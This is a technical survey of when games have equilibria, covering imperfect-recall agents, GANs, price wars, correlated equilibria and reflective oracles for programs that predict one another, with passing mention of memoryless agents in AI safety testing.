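No profile is even close to an equilibrium. The agent can guarantee itself at most ¼, by tossing a fair coin at each call, while the opponent cannot hold it below ½. Every profile's duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response, is therefore at least the difference, ¼. This means at least one player can always gain ⅛ or more. The larger of the two gains is in fact never below about 0.207, a minimum reached when the agent outputs 1 with probability 0.707 at each call and the opponent guesses evenly. Tewolde, Zhang and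 colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when its smallest duality gap is zero, whichever family of policies the players may use.

A coin toss fixes the problem if both calls can read the result and the opponent can't. The agent tosses the coin before the first call and outputs the result in both calls. It then wins half the time whatever the opponent guesses, which is twice what it could guarantee without the coin. Guessing heads or tails with equal probability is a best response for the opponent, and these strategies form an equilibrium.

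### Imperfect recall

An agent has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has observed and done, and imperfect recall otherwise. It can randomise by drawing a whole plan at the start, or by choosing randomly and independently at each decision, which is called a behavioural policy. In 1953 Harold Kuhn showed that with perfect recall the two methods can produce the same distributions over outcomes. This equivalence fails for the forgetful agent, because no behavioural policy produces 00 and 11 each with probability 1/2.

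Wichardt's *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (2008) gave the first widely cited example of a finite game without an equilibrium in behavioural policies. Tewolde and colleagues retell a version of this game as a penalty shoot-out. A shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two choices match. They note that drawing a whole plan at random would restore an equilibrium, but they exclude this option because it "would imply a form of memory". So whether the game has an equilibrium can depend on an engineering detail, such as whether two calls to a model share a random seed.

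Remembering the first bit would also restore an equilibrium, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and then copies it. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a test for two-player games in which players forget only their own actions. Such a game has an equilibrium in behavioural policies if and only if the version with memory has one in which players act identically in situations they could not tell apart in the original game. The forgetful agent's game fails this test because copying the first bit means acting differently after 0 and after 1.

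Developers may have good reasons to build agents that forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learns about unsuitable candidates. Another example is safety testing in simulation, which works only if the agent can't tell whether it is in a test, so the agent must not remember earlier tests. A team whose members share a goal but can't communicate is equivalent to one forgetful agent, so the two calls in the game above could be two copies of a model running on different servers.

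A more severe kind of forgetting is absent-mindedness, in which the agent doesn't know whether it has already acted. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows that forgetfulness and absent-mindedness can each eliminate every equilibrium in behavioural policies, because best-response sets are not convex. For absent-minded agents, drawing a deterministic plan at random can be worse than randomising at each step. In a standard example, a driver gets 0 for taking the first motorway exit, 4 for the second and 1 for neither, and cannot tell the exits apart. Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1, so no mixture of those two plans earns more than 1. Exiting with probability ⅓ each time earns 4 × ⅔ × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/3. An absent-minded agent therefore needs to draw a behavioural policy at random at the start and then randomise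 again at each decision.

Checking whether a particular game has an equilibrium is computationally hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that distinguishing games with an exact equilibrium from games without even an approximate one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for two-player zero-sum games. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ contains problems harder than any in NP.

### Treating each decision as a separate player

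One option is to weaken the definition of equilibrium. In a **multiselves equilibrium**, the agent cannot gain by changing any single decision while its other decisions stay the same. If both calls and the opponent toss fair coins, the agent wins with probability ¼ whether a given call outputs 0 or 1, so changing one call alone does not help. The profile is therefore a multiselves equilibrium, although the agent could double its payoff by changing both calls together.

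In this game, an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, applied to three players instead of two. Absent-minded agents require a more careful definition of equilibrium, because one decision rule governs several moves. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that, with a suitable definition, every finite game has a multiselves equilibrium.

Such an equilibrium can be very bad for the agent. Suppose an agent with no opponent makes two decisions. It gets 1,000 if it goes right both times, 1 if it goes left both times, and nothing otherwise. Going left twice is a multiselves equilibrium, since changing one decision alone reduces the payoff to zero.

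The concept's main advantage is that ordinary optimisation methods can find these equilibria when there is only one agent. Tewolde and colleagues compared several methods on 61 decision problems with imperfect recall. Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the true optimum, finished only on tiny problems. Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past, usually converged much faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and it reached payoffs at least as high as gradient descent did.

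### Why limited memory is often harmless

An agent with limited memory does not always face this problem. Zhu and Lin (2026), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, study Markov games in which each agent sees the current state and remembers the last *K* rounds. They prove that, for every finite *K*, such a game with discounted payoffs has an equilibrium in behavioural policies with *K*-round memory.

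This is because, once the other agents' policies are fixed, their next moves depend only on the current state and the last *K* rounds, so nothing older affects the future. The remaining agent therefore faces an ordinary decision problem whose "state" is exactly what it can see. In each such state it can mix the tied best actions in any proportion, so its set of best responses is convex, as in Fink's theorem. The forgetful agent differs because its first bit still affects its payoff after the agent has forgotten that bit.

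Longer memory can add equilibria without removing the old ones. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, memoryless players can only defect in equilibrium. With a memory of one round, both can play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players cooperate throughout, and this is an equilibrium if they care enough about future payoffs.

The result concerns agents that randomise at each step, not opponents that draw a whole policy before the match. Suppose player 2 in repeated Matching Pennies tosses a coin once and then always shows that side. Player 1 breaks even on average in the first round, but can win every later round by copying the side it saw. If player 2 tossed a new coin each round, player 1 could do no better than break even on average. Zhu and Lin show that the best response to a random draw of policies may require unlimited memory,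 and that finding it is as hard as solving a class of decision problems with a hidden, fixed context.

### Agents restricted to one policy

The simplest case of a restricted policy class is Matching Pennies without mixing, which has no equilibrium. Restricting each agent to a single neural network can cause the same problem, even if the network's outputs are random, because averaging the parameters of two networks gives a third network whose behaviour need not resemble the average of theirs.

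A generative adversarial network (GAN) is an example. It consists of a generator that turns random noise into artificial data, and a discriminator that tries to distinguish these from real data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove that several standard versions can lack an equilibrium when the generator is too limited to reproduce the data. Their proof covers normally distributed data and a linear generator whose output cannot be as spread out as the data. Not every limited generator causes this problem. If the output must instead be more spread out than the data, at least two of these versions do have an equilibrium. In one version, the Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator assigns a score *D*(*x*) to each data point *x*, and the score may not change faster than *x* does. The discriminator's payoff, which the generator tries to minimise, is

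average of *D* over real data − average of *D* over generated data.

Let the real data be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator can output only normal distributions with a standard deviation of at most 1 and, to keep the numbers small, a mean between −1 and 1.

1. The generator with the best worst case has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium would have to use it.
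2. The discriminator's best response, up to a constant, is *D*(*x*) = |*x*|, because real data lie further from zero. Its payoff is about 0.80.
3. Against this discriminator, the generator does better by moving its mean to 1 or to −1. Either move reduces the discriminator's payoff to about 0.43, so the profile was not an equilibrium.

The two shifted generators tie, but averaging their means gives the original generator, which does worse. Tossing a coin to choose one of the two generators, instead of averaging their means, gives an equilibrium with a payoff of about 0.43. The score |*x*| is a best response to that mixture, and both generators are best responses to |*x*|.

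This repair works in general. If each agent has a finite list of policies, we can treat each policy as one action. Zhu and Lin (2025) use this construction for policies with limited memory in the full version of their paper, and Nash's theorem then gives an equilibrium in probabilities over the list. For a compact continuum of parameter settings and continuous payoffs, the theorem of Fan and Glicksberg gives an equilibrium in probability distributions over the settings. However, an agent must store several policies and keep its draw secret, and a complete list of deterministic policies can be very long even for a small sequential problem.

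Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three kinds of GAN on each of two image collections, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six experiments, the generator's objective improved quickly while the images lost their quality. The generator could not have improved its objective at an equilibrium, so training had not ended at one. The games may still have equilibria that training missed.

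Their alternative, the proximal equilibrium, lets the discriminator readjust a little before one judges whether the generator has gained by deviating. Image quality did not decline when they repeated the test with this adjusted objective. Training on the adjusted objective also raised the Inception score, a common measure of image quality, in all four configurations they compared on a third dataset. In one, it rose from 5.12 to 5.72.

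### Payoffs that jump when prices are equal

Continuity fails in many markets because a tiny price cut can win every customer. Suppose two firms sell the same product to one buyer, who will pay up to 3 and chooses the cheaper offer. Firm 1 can supply it at a cost of 1 and firm 2 at a cost of 2. If their prices are equal, a fair coin flip determines who makes the sale. The rule for resolving such ties is called a **sharing rule**.

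If firm 2 charges 2, firm 1 earns 0.9 by charging 1.9 and 0.99 by charging 1.99. It can always earn more by moving closer to 2, but if it charges exactly 2, its expected profit falls to 0.5. Firm 1's best-response set is therefore empty. No pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium.

If the sharing rule instead gives firm 1 the sale whenever prices are equal, both firms charging 2 becomes an equilibrium. Firm 1 earns 1 and would lose the sale by charging more. Firm 2 earns nothing and could win the sale only at a loss.

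In 1990 Leo Simon and William Zame turned this idea into a general theorem by letting the solution of the game determine the sharing rule instead of fixing it in advance. Where payoffs jump, the rule may assign any weighted average of the values that payoffs approach from nearby actions. If the action sets are compact and payoffs are bounded, at least one such rule gives the game an equilibrium in mixed policies.

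One can find the tie-breaking rule by first restricting prices to whole cents. Under the coin-toss rule, firm 1 charging 1.99 and firm 2 charging 2.00 is then an equilibrium, and firm 1 always makes the sale. As the price steps shrink, both prices converge to 2 and firm 1 still makes every sale, so the rule for ties at the limit must favour firm 1. This helps a modeller who assumed the coin toss only for convenience, but not one who studies a platform that really tosses a coin.

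In 1999, Philip Reny instead kept the payoffs as they are and asked when an equilibrium still exists. His condition, **better-reply security**, applies to every action profile that is not an equilibrium and to any payoffs the players approach as their actions approach that profile. It requires that at least one player have an action that earns strictly more than that player's limiting payoff, even if the others change their actions slightly. This condition guarantees an equilibrium without mixing if action sets are compact and convex, payoffs are bounded, and, for any fixed actions of the others, the actions that give a player at least a given payoff form a convex set.

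With costs of 1 and 2 and the coin-toss rule, the condition fails when both firms charge 2. As firm 1's price rises towards 2, profits approach 1 and 0. Firm 1 can't be sure of more than 1, because firm 2 might charge slightly less than 2, and firm 2 can't make a profit. If both firms had a cost of 1, the condition would hold. For example, if both charged 2.5, at least one firm's limiting profit would be 0.75 or less, and that firm could secure 1.4 by charging 2.4. In that game's equilibrium, both firms charge 1.

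The original game has an equilibrium in mixed policies under the coin-toss rule. Firm 1 charges 2, and firm 2 draws its price uniformly at random between 2 and 2.5. Firm 2 never makes a sale and is indifferent among these prices, but its random price makes it unprofitable for firm 1 to charge more than 2. Exact ties have probability zero, so the sharing rule no longer matters.

### Approximate and correlated equilibria

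When the only problem is a discontinuity, it is often enough to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small ε. In the price war with costs of 1 and 2, firm 1 can gain less than 0.01 when the prices are 1.99 and 2, and moving its price closer to 2 makes this gain as small as one likes. But for the forgetful agent, no profile brings ε below about 0.207, because the agent has no way to coordinate its choices.

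In a **correlated equilibrium**, an outside mediator coordinates the players by drawing a profile of pure policies from a known probability distribution and privately telling each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what its own recommendation reveals about the others' recommendations. For the forgetful agent, the mediator can draw 00 or 11 with equal probability and independently recommend either guess to the opponent with equal probability.

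Private recommendations can also produce a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers each dare or yield. Both get 0 if both dare and 6 if both yield. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the mediator picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one driver yields. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to dare or yield, so yielding earns 4 on average and daring earns 3.5. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring earns 7 and yielding earns 6. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5. Their total of 10 exceeds the highest total in any Nash equilibrium, which is about 9.33.

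Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, because it has a Nash equilibrium in mixtures over whole policies, and every such equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. For a game given as a payoff table, linear programming finds one quickly. Fox and colleagues point out that sequential games can have exponentially many pure policies, and they consider a mediator who gives each recommendation only when the player has to move. In their example, a job applicant is hardworking or lazy with equal probability and sends the employer a costless signal. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium, the employer never hires, so the applicant gets 0 and the employer gets 6. With staggered recommendations, the mediator can tell only a hardworking applicant which signal will lead to a job. A lazy applicant has to guess and succeeds half the time. The applicant's expected payoff rises to 3.5 and the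 employer's to 6.5.

### Equilibrium cycles

If agents keep adjusting their actions and never settle, a set of actions may describe their behaviour better than a single profile. Walunj, Singhal and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Cycle*, define such a set for players who don't randomise. An equilibrium cycle is a closed set of profiles, made up of one set of actions per player, with three properties:

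- **Stability:** while the others stay in their sets, each player has an action in its own set that beats every action outside it.
- **Unrest:** at every profile in the set, some player can gain by switching to another action in its set, and that action also beats every action outside.
- **Minimality:** no smaller closed set of this form has the first two properties.

One of their examples is a price war in which each firm can pay a fixed cost to operate or stay out of the market. Suppose that customers buy 5 − *p* units at price *p*, each unit costs 1 to make, and the fixed cost is 3. The firm with the lower price serves everyone, and firms with equal prices split the market evenly. A firm alone in the market earns the most at a price of 3, where its profit is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, and breaks even at a price of 2.

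If one firm charges 3, the other slightly undercuts it, and they keep undercutting each other until one reaches 2. The other then leaves the market, the remaining firm raises its price to 3, and the process repeats. For each firm, the equilibrium cycle consists of all prices from 2 to 3 and the option to stay out. If firms don't randomise, approximate equilibria are of little use, since in every profile at least one firm could gain about 0.5 or more by changing its strategy.

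An equilibrium cycle does not specify how often each action occurs, and its actions may differ from those used in a mixed equilibrium. In another of Walunj and colleagues' examples, two firms each place a banner along a road of length 1. A banner holds drivers' attention until they reach the next banner or the end of the road, and both firms get nothing if they choose the same spot. Each firm gains by moving just beyond its rival, until one passes the midpoint and the other gains more by returning to the start. The equilibrium cycle covers positions from 0 to 0.5, while the known mixed equilibrium covers positions from 0 to about 0.63.

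## Programs that predict one another: reflective oracles

A best response is easy to define when the other agents' policies are given. If the agents are programs that can read one another's source code, each first has to predict what the others will do. It can try to do this by running the others, but if program A runs program B and B runs A, each simulation starts another inside it, and neither program ever returns an answer.

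Even with unlimited computing power, two deterministic programs cannot always predict each other. Suppose they play Matching Pennies and each predicts the other's move. Player 2 then shows the side that player 1 will not show, but player 1 predicts this and switches, so at least one of the predictions was wrong. A single program can also make any deterministic predictor wrong by consulting it about the program's own output and then doing the opposite. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, does not solve the problem, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult a halting oracle themselves.

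Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by letting the predictor answer some questions at random.

### The definition and the liar machine

Let *M* be a program that can toss coins and can consult an oracle *O*. A query is a pair (*M*, *p*), where *p* is a rational number between 0 and 1 and *M* is certain to stop and output 0 or 1. It stands for the question "Is the probability that *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. The oracle is **reflective** if two conditions hold for every query:

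- if *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1 with certainty;
- if *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

In both conditions, *M* runs with access to the same oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or randomise between them in any proportion. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

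The liar machine asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If this were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, which would make 1 − *r* equal to 0. If it were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer 0, which would make 1 − *r* equal to 1. The only possibility left is *r* = ½. **Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss.**

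The oracle still gives information about the liar despite the coin toss. It always answers yes when queried whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, and always answers no for 0.51. The liar's query can also use a threshold other than ½. If it uses 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

### An agent that asks which action is better

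Suppose an agent has to choose between actions 0 and 1. A "world program" describes its environment, including any other agents, and returns an outcome for each action the agent might take. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the agent's payoffs from these outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare the actions, Fallenstein and colleagues define a program *E* that runs the world with each action and then outputs 1 with probability

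(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2.

This averages more than ½ if action 1 has the higher expected payoff, and less than ½ if action 0 does. The agent only submits the query (*E*, ½) to the oracle and takes the action it returns.

For example, let action 0 pay $20 and action 1 pay $15. Dividing by 20 gives payoffs of 1 and 0.75, so *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. If both actions paid $20, *E* would output 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle could give either answer. Both actions would then be best responses, so the agent would lose nothing.

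Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the oracle is reflective on this query if and only if the agent always takes an action with the highest expected payoff. The oracle may randomise exactly when the agent is indifferent. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the next, and so on.

The agent avoids the infinite regress because it never simulates other agents. When *E* runs a world that contains other agents of this kind, each makes one oracle call and stops.

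### Reflective answers are Nash equilibria

If every player in a game is such an agent, the conditions on the oracle become the conditions for a Nash equilibrium. One example is Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, where players 1 and 2 choose Head (action 1) with probabilities *p* and *q*. Player 1 earns *q* on average from Head and 1 − *q* from Tail, so player 1's comparison program outputs 1 with probability (*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1)/2 = *q*. The same calculation for player 2 gives 1 − *p*.

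Since the oracle compares *q* with ½, reflectivity allows exactly those values of *p* that are best responses to *q*. It likewise restricts *q* to player 2's best responses to *p*, so the only reflective answers are the equilibrium probabilities, *p* = *q* = ½.

The general theorem covers any number of players with two actions each. The probabilities with which the oracle answers the players' queries form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on those queries. The proof applies the single-agent result to each player. If payoffs are rational numbers, then for every equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that makes the players play it.

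This gives mixed policies an unusual interpretation, in which the randomness comes from the oracle rather than from players randomizing to keep one another indifferent. The players all follow the oracle, whose answers are random only where a player is indifferent, and the consistency condition determines the probabilities.

Fallenstein and colleagues also go in the opposite direction and turn questions for the oracle into a game. Their construction works for any finite set of queries whose programs consult the oracle only about that set, and only a limited number of times. For the liar machine, it needs three players:

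1. The main player's probability of choosing action 1 stands for the oracle's answer. Action 0 pays ½. Action 1 pays 1 if the copy player chooses 0, and nothing otherwise, which on average is the probability that the liar outputs 1.
2. The copy player wants to match the auxiliary player.
3. The auxiliary player bets on the direction in which the copy differs from the main player. Choosing 0 pays if the copy plays 1 while the main player plays 0, and choosing 1 pays in the reverse case.

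If the copy played 1 too often, the auxiliary player would choose 0, and the copy would then also choose 0. In equilibrium, the copy therefore plays 1 with the same probability as the main player, and the main player is indifferent only if that probability is ½. With *n* queries and at most *B* oracle calls per program, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle's answers depend on how programs behave, and the programs' behaviour depends on the answers, so handling all queries at once requires a fixed-point theorem. The proof uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

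A point of the space consists of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list, *query*, gives the probability of a yes for every pair of a program and a threshold. The other, *eval*, gives every program's supposed probability of outputting 1. The correspondence assigns to each point all pairs of new lists that satisfy these rules:

- The new *query*(*M*, *p*) is 1 if the old *eval*(*M*) is greater than *p*, 0 if it is less, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
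- The new *eval*(*M*) follows from one step of computation. If *M* stops with output 0 or 1, it is that number. If *M* turns into another program state, it is the old value of that state. If *M* tosses a coin, it is the weighted average of the two possible next states. If *M* consults the oracle, it is also an average, with weights from the old *query* list.

The conditions of the theorem hold for the following reasons.

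| Condition | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| Compact, convex space | It is a product of copies of the interval [0, 1] |
| Non-empty values | Every rule permits at least one number |
| Convex values | Every rule permits either a single number or the whole interval |
| Closed graph | The rules for *eval* are continuous equations. If *eval*(*M*) exceeds *p* in the limit, it exceeds *p* from some point in the sequence on, so the answers are 1 from then on and in the limit |

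At a fixed point the two lists agree. Following a program *M* for more and more steps shows that *eval*(*M*) is at least the probability that *M* outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. For a program that is certain to output 0 or 1, these bounds are equal and the oracle is reflective.

For other programs, the bounds allow a range of probabilities. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.7. The oracle thus assigns an output even to programs that never produce one, which is useful for learning.

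### Approximating the oracle

The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one is **limit-computable**, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, although one generally cannot tell how close the current guess is. Whether a program halts is also limit-computable, because one can guess no while it is running and change the guess to yes if it stops.

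The algorithm searches through partial oracles. At stage *k*, a partial oracle answers only the first *k* queries in a fixed list, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. Running each program for *k* steps is enough to check whether this partial oracle contradicts itself so far. If it passes, the algorithm looks for a consistent extension to the next stage, and backtracks if there is none. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, and the existence theorem guarantees that some sequence of extensions continues forever. The early answers therefore eventually stop changing, though no one can tell when this has happened.

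Reflective oracles answer questions about program outputs, but they cannot decide whether programs halt. If they could, a program could use one to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself and then do the opposite.

### The grain of truth problem

So far, each agent has known the other agents' programs. A learning agent instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the policies the others might have, and updates it as it observes their moves. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play between such agents in an infinitely repeated game approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if every agent plays a best response to its beliefs and every prior contains a **grain of truth**, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others really use.

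This condition is hard to meet when every agent is learning. Each agent's prior covers some class of policies, and its best response to that prior may fall outside the class that the others consider. Adding the missing policy to the class changes the others' beliefs and hence their best responses, which may then fall outside the class too. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to priors over that class.

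Small examples have long been known. One, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of policies that cooperate until round *t*, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. Against any prior over this class, a best response is again to cooperate up to some round and then defect, so it belongs to the class. If tit-for-tat is added to the class, this no longer holds for every prior.

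Leike and colleagues use the class of all policies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable policy and suitable mixtures of its own members, so a learning agent can represent its beliefs without leaving the class. It also contains a best response to those beliefs. A program with an oracle can estimate each action's value to any precision, but if two values are equal, no finite precision will confirm it, and a program that keeps estimating until one is clearly larger may run forever. A single oracle call that compares the actions settles the choice. Deterministic best responses always exist too, but they are typically not in the class.

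### What learning agents converge to

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give the full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, which the 2016 paper only sketched. The players repeat a computable game forever, know their own payoffs and see one another's actions. Each has a prior that gives positive weight to every policy in the oracle class and plays a best response to its beliefs. With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, for any margin, however small. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing each side about half the time.

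This seems to contradict earlier impossibility theorems. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that adding small random amounts to the payoffs in Matching Pennies makes the probability of exact ties between actions zero. Rational players then do not randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting excludes arbitrary real payoffs and that the oracle can create the ties. Each player's beliefs include programs that may run forever, and the oracle determines what output is assumed for them, so it can shift the estimated values of two actions until they are exactly equal.

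John Nachbar's impossibility theorems assume, among other things, that for every randomising policy in the class there is a deterministic policy, also in the class, that only picks actions the randomising policy plays with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class violates this assumption because it contains a policy that in round *t* does the opposite of the *t*-th program on a list of all programs. Every deterministic policy on the list therefore disagrees with it in at least one round.

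Players who best respond to their beliefs can still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies in which player 1 repeats Head, Head, Tail forever and player 2 always shows Head. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds but could win every round by always showing Head, and player 2 could win every round by adapting to player 1's pattern. Each player's prior contains a grain of truth, but it also makes it nearly certain that any departure from the player's routine leads to a payoff of zero forever. Neither player tries anything else, so neither learns that this is false.

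The remedy is to explore. In **Thompson sampling**, an agent draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, follows an optimal policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this in a computable multiplayer game, then for every ε above zero, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The agents need not know at first that the others exist. Their policies are limit-computable if the oracle is. However, the agents may respond badly in situations that never arise, because they cannot learn about them. If the agents know the game and one another's policies from the start, the oracle can give them an equilibrium that is optimal even in those situations.

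### A predictor that includes itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Their **reflective universal inductor** is a weighted average of the predictions of all programs of a certain kind, typically with more weight on simpler programs. These programs may consult the inductor itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every suitable prior. The inductor's oracle, too, may answer at random only if the probability equals the threshold in the question.

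| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*? | Does the inductor give the next bit a probability greater than *p*? |
| Programs that may run forever | The oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability does not count |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
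| Oracle calls | Unlimited | A limit fixed before the calls for each output bit |
| Planning | Can cover an infinite future | Covers finitely many steps, though the number can grow |

An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program, it may expect the copy to do whatever it does, which makes cooperating look better than defecting. The outcome depends on the agents' priors. In one example, two players repeat the game and care only about the current round. Each gives prior weight α to the hypothesis that the other's move always equals its own. The rest of its prior gives probability *m* to a player that keeps defecting as long as both defect. The players converge to cooperation if α is above *m*/(1 + *m*) and to defection if it is below. For *m* = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2.

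Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents using the inductor converge to a "subjective" equilibrium if they plan further and further ahead with shrinking errors. In this equilibrium, each policy is nearly optimal given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly correct about what actually happens. This is a weak requirement when agents don't know the game. The same paper shows that any combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs. This is because an agent can believe that any deviation would be disastrous and, since it never deviates, never find out otherwise.

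### Who chooses the equilibrium?

In Ann and Bob's coordination game, one reflective oracle makes them play (up, left), another makes them play (down, right), and a third makes both toss fair coins. Each player's program is the same in all three cases. Their reasoning doesn't determine the equilibrium, so the modeler has to fix it by stipulating an oracle.

The players must also share the same oracle. If Ann consulted the oracle for (up, left) and Bob the one for (down, right), she would play up, he would play right, and both would get nothing. Wyeth and colleagues concede that a common oracle is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of one mind. Limit-computability doesn't remove the problem, because the search algorithm makes arbitrary choices among consistent partial oracles, so two agents that ran it with different lists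 of queries could arrive at different equilibria. The inductor has the same gap, as Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior determines it uniquely.

The existence and convergence theorems hold for any shared reflective oracle, so the objection does not undermine them. They show that agents can reason about one another consistently, but they do not explain why the agents would coordinate on one consistent outcome instead of another. Smoothed best responses offer one way to select an equilibrium. Another is to put stronger conditions on the oracle.

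### Correlated oracles

An ordinary reflective oracle answers different queries independently, so the average of two reflective oracles may not be reflective. Suppose we average the oracle for (up, left), with weight ¾, and the oracle for (down, right), with weight ¼. Ann then plays up with probability ¾, and Bob independently plays left with probability ¾. Up earns Ann ¾ on average and down earns her ¼, so a reflective oracle would have her always play up. The combined oracle has her play up only ¾ of the time, so it is not reflective.

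Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, has proposed a correlated version that draws all its answers jointly. Each answer only has to be right on average over the cases in which the oracle gives it. In the example, the oracle can draw (up, left) with probability ¾ and (down, right) with probability ¼. When Ann receives the answer "up", she knows that Bob will play left, so she has no reason to play down instead.

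The oracle acts like the mediator in a correlated equilibrium, and its answers correspond to correlated equilibria rather than Nash equilibria. Because the conditions on the joint distribution are linear, any average of two correlated oracles is also a correlated oracle. One could therefore look for the correlated oracle that maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, but one would still need a way to choose the weights.

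### Cooperative oracles

A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that avoids outcomes which are needlessly bad for the players. The natural criterion is Pareto optimality, meaning that no other reflective oracle makes someone better off and no one worse off. However, an oracle serves all possible programs at once, so the criterion also counts spectators with perverse preferences. Suppose two prisoners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each matches the other's probability of cooperating. Any common probability *p* is consistent and gives each prisoner 1 + *p*, so *p* = 1 is best for both. But if a jailer wants them to do badly, every value of *p* is Pareto-optimal, because raising it hurts the jailer.

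*Stratified* Pareto optimality solves this by looking at who depends on whom. A change of oracle counts as an improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

- the player is better off;
- no one on whom the player depends is worse off;
- nothing changes for anyone who does not depend on the player.

The jailer depends on the prisoners but not vice versa, so the jailer's losses do not count and only *p* = 1 is optimal.

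Proving that such oracles exist is harder than proving that reflective oracles do, because Kakutani's theorem needs convex sets and the set of reflective oracles is not convex, as the example of Ann and Bob shows. The known proof uses compactness. It first finds optimal oracles for each finite set of players, starting with players who depend only on one another, and adds the limits of sequences of such oracles. Some oracle then belongs to all the resulting sets. This oracle may be only a limit of optimal oracles when infinitely many players depend on one another in an endless chain. For ordinary games with finitely many players, it can be fully optimal.

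Even then, the selection is incomplete. If finitely many players respond continuously to one another's probabilities, every Pareto-optimal point among their consistent outcomes results from some cooperative oracle. So the criterion does not single out either equilibrium when Ann prefers one and Bob the other.

Even with a cooperative oracle, two prisoners who maximise their payoffs in the usual way still defect, because mutual defection is their only equilibrium. Copying the other prisoner's probability of cooperating does better against itself. But if the other prisoner always cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than one's own, or with probability 0 if that would be negative, the only consistent outcome is that both defect. No one has found a general policy that cooperates with similar agents, resists exploitation and still takes advantage of opponents who cooperate unconditionally.

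### Conditional oracles

Some agents judge an action by the payoff they expect *given that* they take it. If an agent is certain not to take an action, this expectation is undefined, because it is conditional on an event with probability zero. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and an oracle may answer arbitrarily when the expectation is undefined. The oracle could report that taking the $10 pays nothing. The agent would then take the $5 and never test the report.

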